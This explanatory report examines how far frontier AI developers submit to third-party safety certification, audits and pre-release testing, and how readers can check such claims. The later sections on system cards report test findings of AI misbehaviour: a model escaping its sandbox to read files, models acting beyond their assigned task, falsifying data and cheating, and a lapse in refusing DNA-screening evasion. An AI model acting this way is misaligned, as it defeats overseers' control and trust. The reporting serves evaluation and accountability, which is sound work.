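# How far OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other frontier AI developers submit to third-party safety certification

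## What counts as certification, auditing and testing

A third-party assessment is a check of a product, system or organisation by someone who neither supplies nor uses it. Buyers of toys, aircraft and company shares have relied on such assessments for decades, but the AI industry began using them only recently. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, publish claims about how they test those models for danger and how well their safeguards work, but they keep most of the evidence private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

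When a developer describes its model as "independently assessed", it could mean several things. An auditing firm may have reviewed the company's risk procedures and issued a certificate. A nonprofit may have had the model for two weeks before release and written up what it could do, or a contractor may have spent a few days trying to trick it into giving instructions for a bomb. A government laboratory may have run its own tests and told only the company the results. These assessments support very different conclusions. The wording will soon matter more, because six companies have told the White House that each will hire an "external auditor" by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

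### Whose assessment it is

Other industries settled these terms long ago. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official glossary of the two main international standards bodies, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. A toy maker that tests its own paint carries out a first-party assessment. A shop chain that tests a sample before ordering carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the toy. A laboratory that belongs to neither and tests the toy for heavy metals carries out a third-party assessment, an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

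These definitions are stricter than everyday usage. Under the ISO/IEC wording, an outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control still does first-party work, and so do investors in the product. The classification depends on control, regardless of who pays. The glossary also separates independence, which is freedom from another organisation's authority, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An independent evaluator may still soften a finding because it hopes to see the next model early, a pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe in AI testing today.

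Governments are hard to classify under this scheme. ISO/IEC counts public procurement offices and consumer-protection regulators as second parties, on the ground that they represent users. A state that both tests and buys a model has its own interest in the product, even though it is not the developer.

### What the assessor does

| Activity | What happens | Everyday example | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
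| Certification | An outside body decides that something meets a written standard and states so formally | The safety mark on a kettle | A certificate with a stated scope |
| Audit | A qualified outsider examines records, systems and claims against stated criteria | An accountant's yearly check of a firm's books | An opinion, with or without a certificate |
| External evaluation | Outside testers measure what a model can do or tends to do | A blood test | Measurements, usually with no pass mark |
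| Red-teaming | Paid attackers try to make the model misbehave | A bank pays someone to try to break in | A list of the weaknesses they found |
| Government testing | A state body examines the model, often by agreement with its developer | A public laboratory analyses well water that a household sends in | A report to the developer, sometimes a public summary |

A company can also state for itself that it meets a standard. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration and reserves "certification" for a third party's statement. The two can look much alike on a web page. Even a genuine certificate does not by itself give the reader any contractual or legal guarantee.

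An audit checks how far a company meets requirements known in advance, whereas an evaluation needs only a test procedure. A blood test, for example, gives a cholesterol reading, but a doctor needs a medical guideline to judge whether it is high or normal. AI testing often produces a result without such a guideline. Brundage and colleagues found that organisations define "dangerous capability" differently and often leave the criteria for passing or failing implicit. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outside experts tested its model for knowledge of biological weapons, whatever the result.

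Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, since a failed attack shows only that those testers, with the time and skill they had, did not find a way in. The same holds for evaluations in general, because the worst behaviour that testers see is a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

"Audit" is the loosest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside checks, with deep access to non-public information, of both a developer's claims and its practices against relevant standards. In January 2026 they wrote that this did not yet exist, although they counted a few early reviews as audits at the lowest of four AI Assurance Levels, their proposed grades of confidence. An auditor can assess a company against its own policies, the law or industry practice, so an audit does not have to wait for an international standard.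 However, a developer that promises little can easily comply with its own policies, and Brundage and colleagues concede that verification has limited value where the claims are trivial.

### The chain behind a certificate

An ordinary certificate depends on a chain of organisations. Experts write a standard that defines good practice, since the reader may not know what it looks like. A certification body audits the company against that standard, so the reader doesn't have to take the company's word that it complies. An accreditation body then examines the certification body, which might itself be incompetent or too lenient. The certificate also states its scope, which is the set of products, sites or activities that the audit covered, and a logo on the company's home page does not extend the certificate to anything else.

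The organisation that writes a standard usually leaves certification and accreditation to others. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, issues no certificates and lets nobody use its logo in connection with one, so "certified by ISO" is always wrong. Certification bodies do not have to be accredited. One without accreditation may still be reputable, but the reader has no independent confirmation that it is competent.

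Every link in the chain from standard to certified company now exists for AI management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit against it. The US accreditation body ANAB lists both standards among the accreditation requirements in its publication *ISO/IEC 42001*, and it accredited the certifier DEKRA (2025) in November 2025. The British certifier BSI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had become the first to hold accreditation from ANAB and its British and Dutch counterparts, UKAS and RvA. The think tank CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the certificate holders.

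This kind of accreditation is very new. UKAS was still piloting it when the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. BSI became the first certifier to receive it in January 2026, according to CEPA.

### The missing links for severe risks

Governments worry most that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that it might act against its operators in ways they cannot stop. No accredited certificate covers these risks, and the gap begins with the standard that companies are certified against. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves it to context, contract or law to define what risk is unacceptable. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing weapons risk, but the standard sets no level of weapons assistance at which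 the company fails.

Developers have tried to supply the missing standard themselves with safety frameworks, their published policies on testing for severe risks and responding to what they find, but these do not provide one either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, that they do not fully align with international risk management standards, and that no standardised external audits of compliance with them exist. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that general risk standards are often abstract, drawn up without frontier AI in mind and slow to change.

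Standards bodies have begun working on this gap. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts to join INCITS 594202x, a project meant to produce a framework for the risks peculiar to frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led group, publicly backed it. In April 2026 an international committee meeting in Singapore considered ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would make tests of generative AI easier to reproduce and compare, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). James Gealy of the nonprofit SaferAI, who is the editor of ISO/IEC 42119-8, is also editing a preliminary ISO/IEC project on the safety of AI models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). A common test method would be a real gain, but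 somebody would still have to decide which results are unacceptable.

Until there is an agreed standard, an accreditation body cannot confirm that a firm is competent to certify against it. Brundage and colleagues want a dedicated accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with a supervisory body above it to "audit the auditors", as the United States has for financial auditing. There are also reasons not to rush certification. The UK government, discussing certificates for the methods that assessors use, warned that certification may suggest a consensus that experts have not reached, and that it makes methods harder to update as practice improves. These concerns seem at least as strong for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the models change every few months.

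### The organisations

The developers that matter most here are these:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models.
- xAI makes Grok and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so commitments in SpaceX's name may cover it.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released the weights of some of its models, the numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download.

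The assessors are a more mixed group:

- METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments.
- Apollo Research tests mainly for deception by AI models.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is its British counterpart.
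- BSI, DEKRA and other commercial certifiers audit management systems in many industries and have added AI to their business.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the whole field of dedicated frontier safety evaluation probably had only a few hundred full-time staff. Apollo Research had some 15 to 20 people and METR between 21 and 50, while UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Certifiers instead specialise in checking whether an organisation follows its own procedures. A certifier's name under a claim therefore indicates a different kind of work from METR's, even if the press release uses the same word for both.

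### Five questions to ask of any claim

1. Who assessed? Look for a name, and then for who controlled the work. Developers' reports sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract. Brundage and colleagues single out Google DeepMind as a company that often refers to third-party assessment without identifying the assessor, which leaves nobody for an outsider to ask.

2. Against what written criterion? It may be an international standard, a law or the developer's own safety framework. If there is none, the exercise was a measurement, and words such as "passed" have no fixed meaning.

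3. With what access? With "black-box" access a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the workings, for instance the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. "White-box" access opens up the weights and internal computations. Separately, an assessor may get documents, training details or a version of the model without its usual refusals, which matters because a refusal can hide a capability that an attacker could later unlock. Most evaluators, Brundage and colleagues report, have no more than the public has.

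4. Who paid, and who controls publication? Money for AI assessment comes from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. The contracts are nearly always confidential and negotiated case by case, so an outsider rarely learns whether the assessor was free to publish a bad result. When a developer quotes two favourable sentences from a longer report, it is worth finding out whether the assessor has published the rest.

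5. What follows from a bad result? A certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate, and that hurts most where a law or a customer's contract requires one. An evaluator of a frontier model normally has no such lever. Its findings can still change things: tests by CAISI and UK AISI turned up safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. But where the testing is voluntary and no law intervenes, the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway.

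## How to check a safety certificate

When a frontier developer advertises an AI certificate, it is usually for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work. To check the claim, a reader needs to know what the standard requires and which part of the company the auditors examined.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

In standards, a management system is the set of policies, goals and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its business. ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) lists what such a system must contain when the business is AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, fund it and assign responsibility for it. The company must write down criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and assess its AI risks against them, counting harm to individuals and societies as well as to itself. It must also separately assess how an AI system's deployment,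 intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

The company then chooses its controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists reference controls, and the company records in a "statement of applicability" which of them it uses and why it leaves out the rest. It may leave out a control that it judged unnecessary in its own risk assessment. Once the system is running, the company has to monitor it, audit itself, report to senior management and remove the causes of any failure.

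Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent. Under the standard, it must consider how people might misuse the agent, for example to break into other people's computers, and judge how likely and how serious that would be. It must choose safeguards, and a designated manager must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. An auditor can check that the developer did all of this and kept records. But each developer sets its own risk criteria, so two companies with very different tolerance for the same danger could both conform.

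### From application to renewal

Linford & Company, in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, describes a two-stage audit followed by yearly checks over a three-year cycle. The detailed steps come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers of management systems:

1. Scope. The company proposes which products, sites and teams the certificate will cover. It also states its role, such as "producer" if it builds AI systems or "provider" if it offers them as a service.
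2. First-stage audit. The auditors read the policies, risk assessments and statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for the full audit.
3. Second-stage audit. They interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. They might pick three recent products and ask for the impact assessment of each.
4. Nonconformities. This is the term for any failure to meet a requirement. A missing signature on one review would probably be minor, and the certifier can accept a plan to fix it. If the company had never carried out a risk assessment, that would be major, and the certifier must verify the correction before it issues a certificate.
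5. Decision. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.
6. Surveillance. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller audit. If they find serious problems, the certifier can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.
7. Renewal. Before the three years end, the company goes through a fuller audit again.

The certifier normally shares the audit report only with its client. Outsiders learn that the company holds a certificate, but not how many nonconformities the auditors found.

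ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all kinds of management systems, and an auditor who knows factories may not know much about machine learning. In July 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) therefore published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) attributes the need for specific rules on staff competence to the newness of the market. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, remote audits and sampling across several sites, and ISO/IEC made its annex on audit time compulsory. Without that last rule, a certifier could undercut its rivals by sending fewer people for fewer days. These rules all concern the audit of a management system, and none requires the auditor to test a model.

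### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier developers to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It named the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and Schellman's accreditor, the American body ANAB, which is more than many companies disclose. The specialised rules for AI certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out six months after the certificate, so Schellman's original audit predates them.

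In the announcement, Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The key elements it listed included "rigorous testing and monitoring" to verify that systems behave as intended. Under this standard, a certifier such as Schellman confirms that the company has a process for testing and follows it. The certificate doesn't show that Schellman tested Claude, although a reader could take the announcement that way.

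Anthropic's announcement contains no scope statement and refers readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. The scope statement is a certificate's most informative line. Manimbo and Sigman, who both work for Schellman, write in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026) that a company certifies "a very explicit scope" that includes its role, the function the AI supports and the names of the systems covered. Oracle, another Schellman client, for example, lists separate management systems for its cloud AI, health and life sciences services, and gives its roles for the health services as provider and producer.

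Anthropic's help pages list its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, next to its security credentials, in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and send users of the Free, Pro and Max plans to a different article. So the certificate very probably covers the commercial products. Only its scope statement can confirm whether it also covers the consumer versions of Claude or the training of new models.

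The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public register called STAR in which companies post security and AI assessments. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the date 21 October 2025, nine months after Anthropic's announcement. The entry confirms little more than that the certificate exists, because it gives no certifier, scope or expiry date.

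Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials it maintains, and no suspension or withdrawal is publicly known. On the usual three-year cycle, it would run until about January 2028, provided that Anthropic passes the yearly audits. The best place to confirm this is the certifier, Schellman. Under its *ISO Business Policy*, anyone may look up the status of a client's certificate, and its *ISO Certificate Directory* is searchable by company name, certificate number or standard. Websites that compare vendors are less reliable. Efros' *Anthropic Claude* still recorded "no ISO/IEC 42001 attestation" for Anthropic as of May 2026, sixteen months after the announcement.

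### What the other developers show

OpenAI describes a broader scope than Anthropic does but gives less detail about the audit. Its *Security & privacy* page states that it maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its consumer and business products and models, as both producer and provider. The words "models" and "producer" suggest that at least some development work is in scope. However, OpenAI names no certifier there and gives no date. It claims to maintain "certifications" for information security, but for AI it claims only a management system, which any company can maintain without an auditor. Only a badge further down the page reads "ISO 42001 Certified".

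Other evidence supports the badge. CEPA counts OpenAI among the certificate holders, and *OpenAI*, a page on the tracking site StackPosture, recorded the certification on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a July table showing which products each audit covers, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, perhaps only because the table is about security and privacy. OpenAI very likely holds the certificate, but a buyer should still ask for a copy to learn the certifier's name, which is needed to check the certifier's accreditation and look up the certificate's status.

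xAI has shown no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in public, and neither has its parent SpaceX. One may exist all the same: in its xAI's *Security* FAQ, updated in May 2026, the company refers customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement to its Trust Center for current information on certifications. In the STAR register, Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) has contained a questionnaire about Grok since January. xAI filled it in itself, mostly a matter of answering yes, no or not applicable. The company also mentions the standard in its safety framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) "references" ISO/IEC 42001 together with US government guidance and industry best practices, but a company can refer to a standard without meeting it, and no auditor needs to agree.

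CEPA names Google Cloud as the certificate holder for Google, and says that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have certified parts of their AI operations. The scope statement is especially important here because ISO/IEC 42001 defines the "organization" as only the part of a larger entity within the scope of the management system. A certificate for Google Cloud therefore need not cover Google DeepMind, where Google develops Gemini.

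Microsoft has gone beyond the ISO certificate. In November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and the software company Zendesk as the first to reach "STAR for AI Level 2". Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists three requirements: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, a completed questionnaire on AI security controls, and a score for the quality of the answers. The human auditing in Level 2 comes from the ISO certificate, since companies describe their own controls in the questionnaire and an automated tool scores their answers.

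The AI programme's Level 2 label is easy to confuse with an older one. In early 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance still listed Anthropic's ISO certificate under "STAR Level 2", its general heading for third-party audits. But Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) listed Anthropic as a participant in the AI programme and credited only Microsoft and Zendesk with full Level 2 certification.

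Meta is missing from CEPA's list and has no known public ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though it may hold one that it doesn't advertise. Releasing model weights wouldn't prevent it from getting certified. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate applies to the management system for its open-source Granite models, so a developer can evidently include its models in the scope if it wants to.

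### Security certificates

The same trust pages usually carry badges for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which are older and concern information security. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A "Type 1" report describes the controls on a given date, and a "Type 2" report also tests whether they worked over a period. The latest Type 2 report on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, for instance, covers July 2025 to June 2026. ISO 27001 works like ISO/IEC 42001, but for an information security management system.

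OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all claim SOC 2 Type 2, and OpenAI and Anthropic also claim ISO 27001. These may matter more to a hospital or law firm than any AI certificate because they concern the risk that confidential documents will leak, but they don't cover whether the model would help someone attack a hospital.

Security overlaps with severe risk in one respect, because thieves who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. But the ISO 27001 certificate that OpenAI describes on its portal covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so a reader can't infer from it how well OpenAI protects the weights of an unreleased model. Coverage also varies among products on sale. In OpenAI's July table, ChatGPT Business has only two of the three security and privacy credentials that ChatGPT Enterprise has.

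Self-assessments can also be mistaken for audits. OpenAI writes on its security page that its business products and API "have been evaluated by the Cloud Security Alliance" register. The register entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), is at Level 1, which is for self-assessments. OpenAI discloses this on its badge, which is labelled "Self-Assessment", but someone who read only the sentence could think the products had been audited.

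### Marks for products and agents

Several newer schemes certify a product instead of an organisation. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a file. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures such agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) describes the certificate as applying to a specific AI system or product, with quarterly red-teaming and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. The voice company ElevenLabs reports in *What is AIUC-1* that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. SecurityBrief UK reports that companies in the STAR register can now display an AIUC-1 mark beside their other credentials.

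An AIUC certificate comes closer to what most people imagine a safety certificate to be, because someone has tested the product by attacking it. Its weakness is that AIUC has a commercial reason to certify, since it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. AIUC's founders reply that they also have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it insures.

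Frontier developers have links to AIUC-1, but none is publicly known to have certified a model under it. A web page promoting AIUC-1 lists Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a senior Microsoft executive among the contributors and consortium members. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* adds that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC and that its founders came from places including Anthropic and METR. These links do not mean that Claude or Copilot is certified. When a customer certifies an agent built on Claude, the certificate covers that agent, not Claude.

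UL Solutions, the American company known for the UL mark on electrical goods, also offers certification for products that contain AI. Here too, no frontier developer is publicly known to have put a general-purpose model through the process. It is much easier to write a product standard for a kettle, which has one main use and can hurt people in only a few ways, than for a model that millions of people use for different things.

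### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

Companies and certifiers make a reasonable case for the certificate. CEPA describes it as evidence, for nervous corporate customers, that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had provided structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy while legislation lagged behind. Manimbo and Sigman report that companies with verifiable controls win customers faster and have less difficulty making sales. They sell the audits, but the claim is plausible because a buyer who trusts the certificate can skip part of its own questionnaire.

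The audit may also do some good inside the company. Manimbo and Sigman explain that a client must keep a formal register of its AI risks and show it to the external auditor. The auditor reads this register, which the public never sees, and returns a year later to ask what happened to the risks in it. A company that ignores its written procedures therefore has a fair chance of being caught. xAI has not publicly shown that it submits to this check on carelessness.

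The certificate is much weaker evidence about severe risks. Linford & Company, which sells certification services, says that certification does not endorse any particular AI system, model or vendor. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, so a developer whose model gave useful help with a biological weapon could keep its certificate if it had followed its own procedure and a manager had accepted the risk.

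The audit may also miss the places where severe risks arise. Schellman's AI lead writes in *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) that organisations generally build the scope around customer-facing services because customers ask for the certificates, though organisations may include more. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* reports that only a subset of companies include their internal use of AI. This hardly matters for a bank that buys a chatbot, but a frontier developer trains its models and may run them internally for months before any customer sees them. During that time a model could be stolen or could do damage on the company's own systems, and a certificate that covers only the finished service would not address either risk.

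A developer can train and release a new model between yearly audits, and the certificate stays valid because it is not specific to any model.

The Cloud Security Alliance has begun to address part of this gap. In April 2026 its nonprofit offshoot, the CSAI Foundation, announced a "Catastrophic Risk Annex" to STAR for AI. Security Boulevard describes the annex as aimed at failures that the existing controls do not fully address. Until such an annex is in use, a buyer concerned about severe risks can ask the developer for the scope statement, to see whether it covers training and internal use, and the statement of applicability, to see which controls the company judged unnecessary.

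## How to read outside test results published with a model

An auditor can certify a company's AI management without running any of its models. For evidence about a model itself, readers have to turn to the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a release (xAI calls it a "model card"). Most of a typical card covers the developer's own tests. Outside testing gets a few pages or a single sentence, though some outside testers also publish their own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that publishing detailed results lets other experts check the method. Several developers share such details privately with government institutes, which does not let the public check the method.

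### How an engagement runs

Private evaluations usually start with a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication. OpenAI set the same condition for GPT-5 in 2025, and METR noted then that no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR has warned readers not to mistake an evaluation on these terms for formal oversight.

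The agreement can also protect the tester. Anthropic lets outside evaluators use a connection that doesn't store what they type, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. If a developer kept the test questions, they could end up in the training data for its next model, which might then score well because it was trained on them.

Next, the developer supplies a version of the model, which may be an early snapshot from training or the "launch candidate" it expects to release. Tests on a snapshot can begin sooner, but the developer may keep training the model afterwards, so a good report lists the version tested for each result.

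The tester also needs to know which safeguards are on. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they may add separate programs, called classifiers, that block requests or answers. Testing with all safeguards on shows roughly what a customer could get from the model, while testing with them all off shows roughly what a thief or a successful attacker could get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and a variant without the usual safeguards, which OpenAI calls "railfree".

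METR also received the model's unedited reasoning text, known as its chain of thought, which can reveal that the model cheated to reach the right answer or suspected it was being tested. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding tool and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

Outside testers often have little time with a model before its release. UK AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. For GPT-5, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks. Short access matters most when testers find nothing, because they might have found problems with more time.

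METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon suite, a set of software tasks it uses to estimate how long a job a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR warned that the resulting figure depended heavily on what it detected in the model's attempts and how it treated those findings, so quoting the figure alone leaves out a caveat that METR attached to it.

A tester's own report may have needed the developer's approval. Under the terms for GPT-5 that the Future of Life Institute describes, OpenAI and the testers agreed on excerpts for the system card, but OpenAI had the final say over what went into it. Testers also needed OpenAI's approval for their own reports if they relied on access before release. They could publish freely on tests they ran independently on the public model after launch.

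### A strong test and a weak one

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a good example of a substantial test. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. It delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary and full technical report on 2 December.

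In one test, SecureBio measured whether an AI agent could get round the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio then tested the safeguards one layer at a time. It expected the model to refuse even with OpenAI's biological classifiers off, because the model's own training was intact and earlier pre-release versions had refused every such request. GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio judged that a user could apply that help to a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

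Customers on the ordinary service would not have got this help, because the classifiers blocked every request. The weakness would have mattered if an attacker had bypassed the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. A tester with only the public version would have seen every request refused and missed the weakness.

The capability results were less dramatic. An early variant scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. That is about three points above GPT-6 Astra, and the expert baseline is 21.6%. The model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer, so these scores measure what the model knows rather than how much an ordinary user could extract.

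SecureBio kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. SecureBio also checked its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. But it had the updated launch candidates for only a week before its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days after the report, which left little time to fix a difficult problem. There is also no agreed score at which a model's knowledge of virology counts as too much.

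SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, contains a much weaker passage. (xAI now does business as SpaceXAI.) In its section on hacking ability, the company writes that it let outside evaluators test the model in an unrestricted configuration, and that they "corroborated the results" of its own tests. The section gives no other details about the outside test.

An unrestricted configuration is right for measuring capability. But the reader doesn't learn who the evaluators were, how long they had or which tests they ran. "Corroborated" could mean that they repeated the company's tests and got the same scores, or that they read the scores and found them plausible. SpaceXAI gives no figures from the evaluators, only figures from its own tests, such as 79.7% on CyberGym, where a model reproduces known software flaws.

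SpaceXAI is much more open about outside tests of useful work. It thanks 14 evaluation partners by name and credits many scores for coding, office work and engineering to the firm that measured them. One of the 14, Scale AI, also ran a safety test, in which Grok 4.6 handled requests about radiological and nuclear weapons correctly 97.9% of the time. SpaceXAI may have a good reason for keeping the hacking testers anonymous, such as a government client or a tester's request.

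The corroboration also covers only hacking. In biology, SpaceXAI reports 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and credits no outside evaluator with the result. That is higher than SecureBio's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the two may not be comparable because scores depend on the set-up and on how the tester counts refusals. SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.6 stays below the safety thresholds in SpaceXAI's own framework. An outside opinion on that conclusion would be worth having because the score is about three times the expert baseline.

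The most telling difference between the two passages is that SecureBio reported a finding unwelcome to OpenAI, gave a figure for it, and described what OpenAI did in response. A sound test can also find nothing wrong. Readers then need the dates, configurations and figures even more, because these are the only signs that the testers looked hard enough.

### Other outside tests in OpenAI's cards

SecureBio was one of several outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, also covers a laboratory automation test by Sequitur Research. Turner (2026) writes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. UK AISI looked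 for misaligned behaviour and found some, according to a section heading in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the card. AISI also tested the model's hacking ability with the safeguards disabled, which it describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists outside work by Gray Swan, UK AISI and Apollo Research. Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. UK AISI tested whether the model stayed within its assigned task. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of cases the model still took actions outside the task, including simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the testers had spelled out the limits. Apollo found that the model falsified data much less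 often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its results were mixed overall.

OpenAI deserves some credit for printing unfavourable findings in its own launch document, but it gives them little space. The section on Apollo's tests, which evaluate whether OpenAI's most capable model deceives people, takes up less than a page (page 43 of the PDF). UK AISI's alignment tests get about two pages.

### Anthropic's cards

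Anthropic used several outside testers in 2026, and the summaries of their work in its system cards need careful reading. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that the model was well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and added that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". METR is a named and qualified tester, so this is better evidence than anonymous corroboration. But "consistent with" is Anthropic's phrase, and it could describe either a thorough test that reached the same conclusion or a brief one that found nothing to contradict it. Readers need the details of the test to tell which.

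The phrase also covers only one risk. METR's result on AI research doesn't show whether Anthropic's judgment about weapons, in the same summary, is correct. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 stayed below its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but admitted that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Anthropic reported five hacking tests for Claude Opus 5, along with external testing by UK AISI on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Overall, Anthropic found the model more capable than Claude Opus 4.8 but less capable than Mythos 5.

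During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a tester runs a model, and read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the event "for transparency" and itself rated the severity as low. The summary doesn't name the partner. Anthropic's rating may well be right, but a reader would need the partner's account of which files the model could reach to check it.

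### xAI's cards

xAI has reported outside tests for several Grok models, always briefly. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, it said that third-party evaluators had tried out its refusal policy on an early snapshot. The results in that card are from the final version unless the company says otherwise, so a reader can't assume that the outsiders tested the model that customers received.

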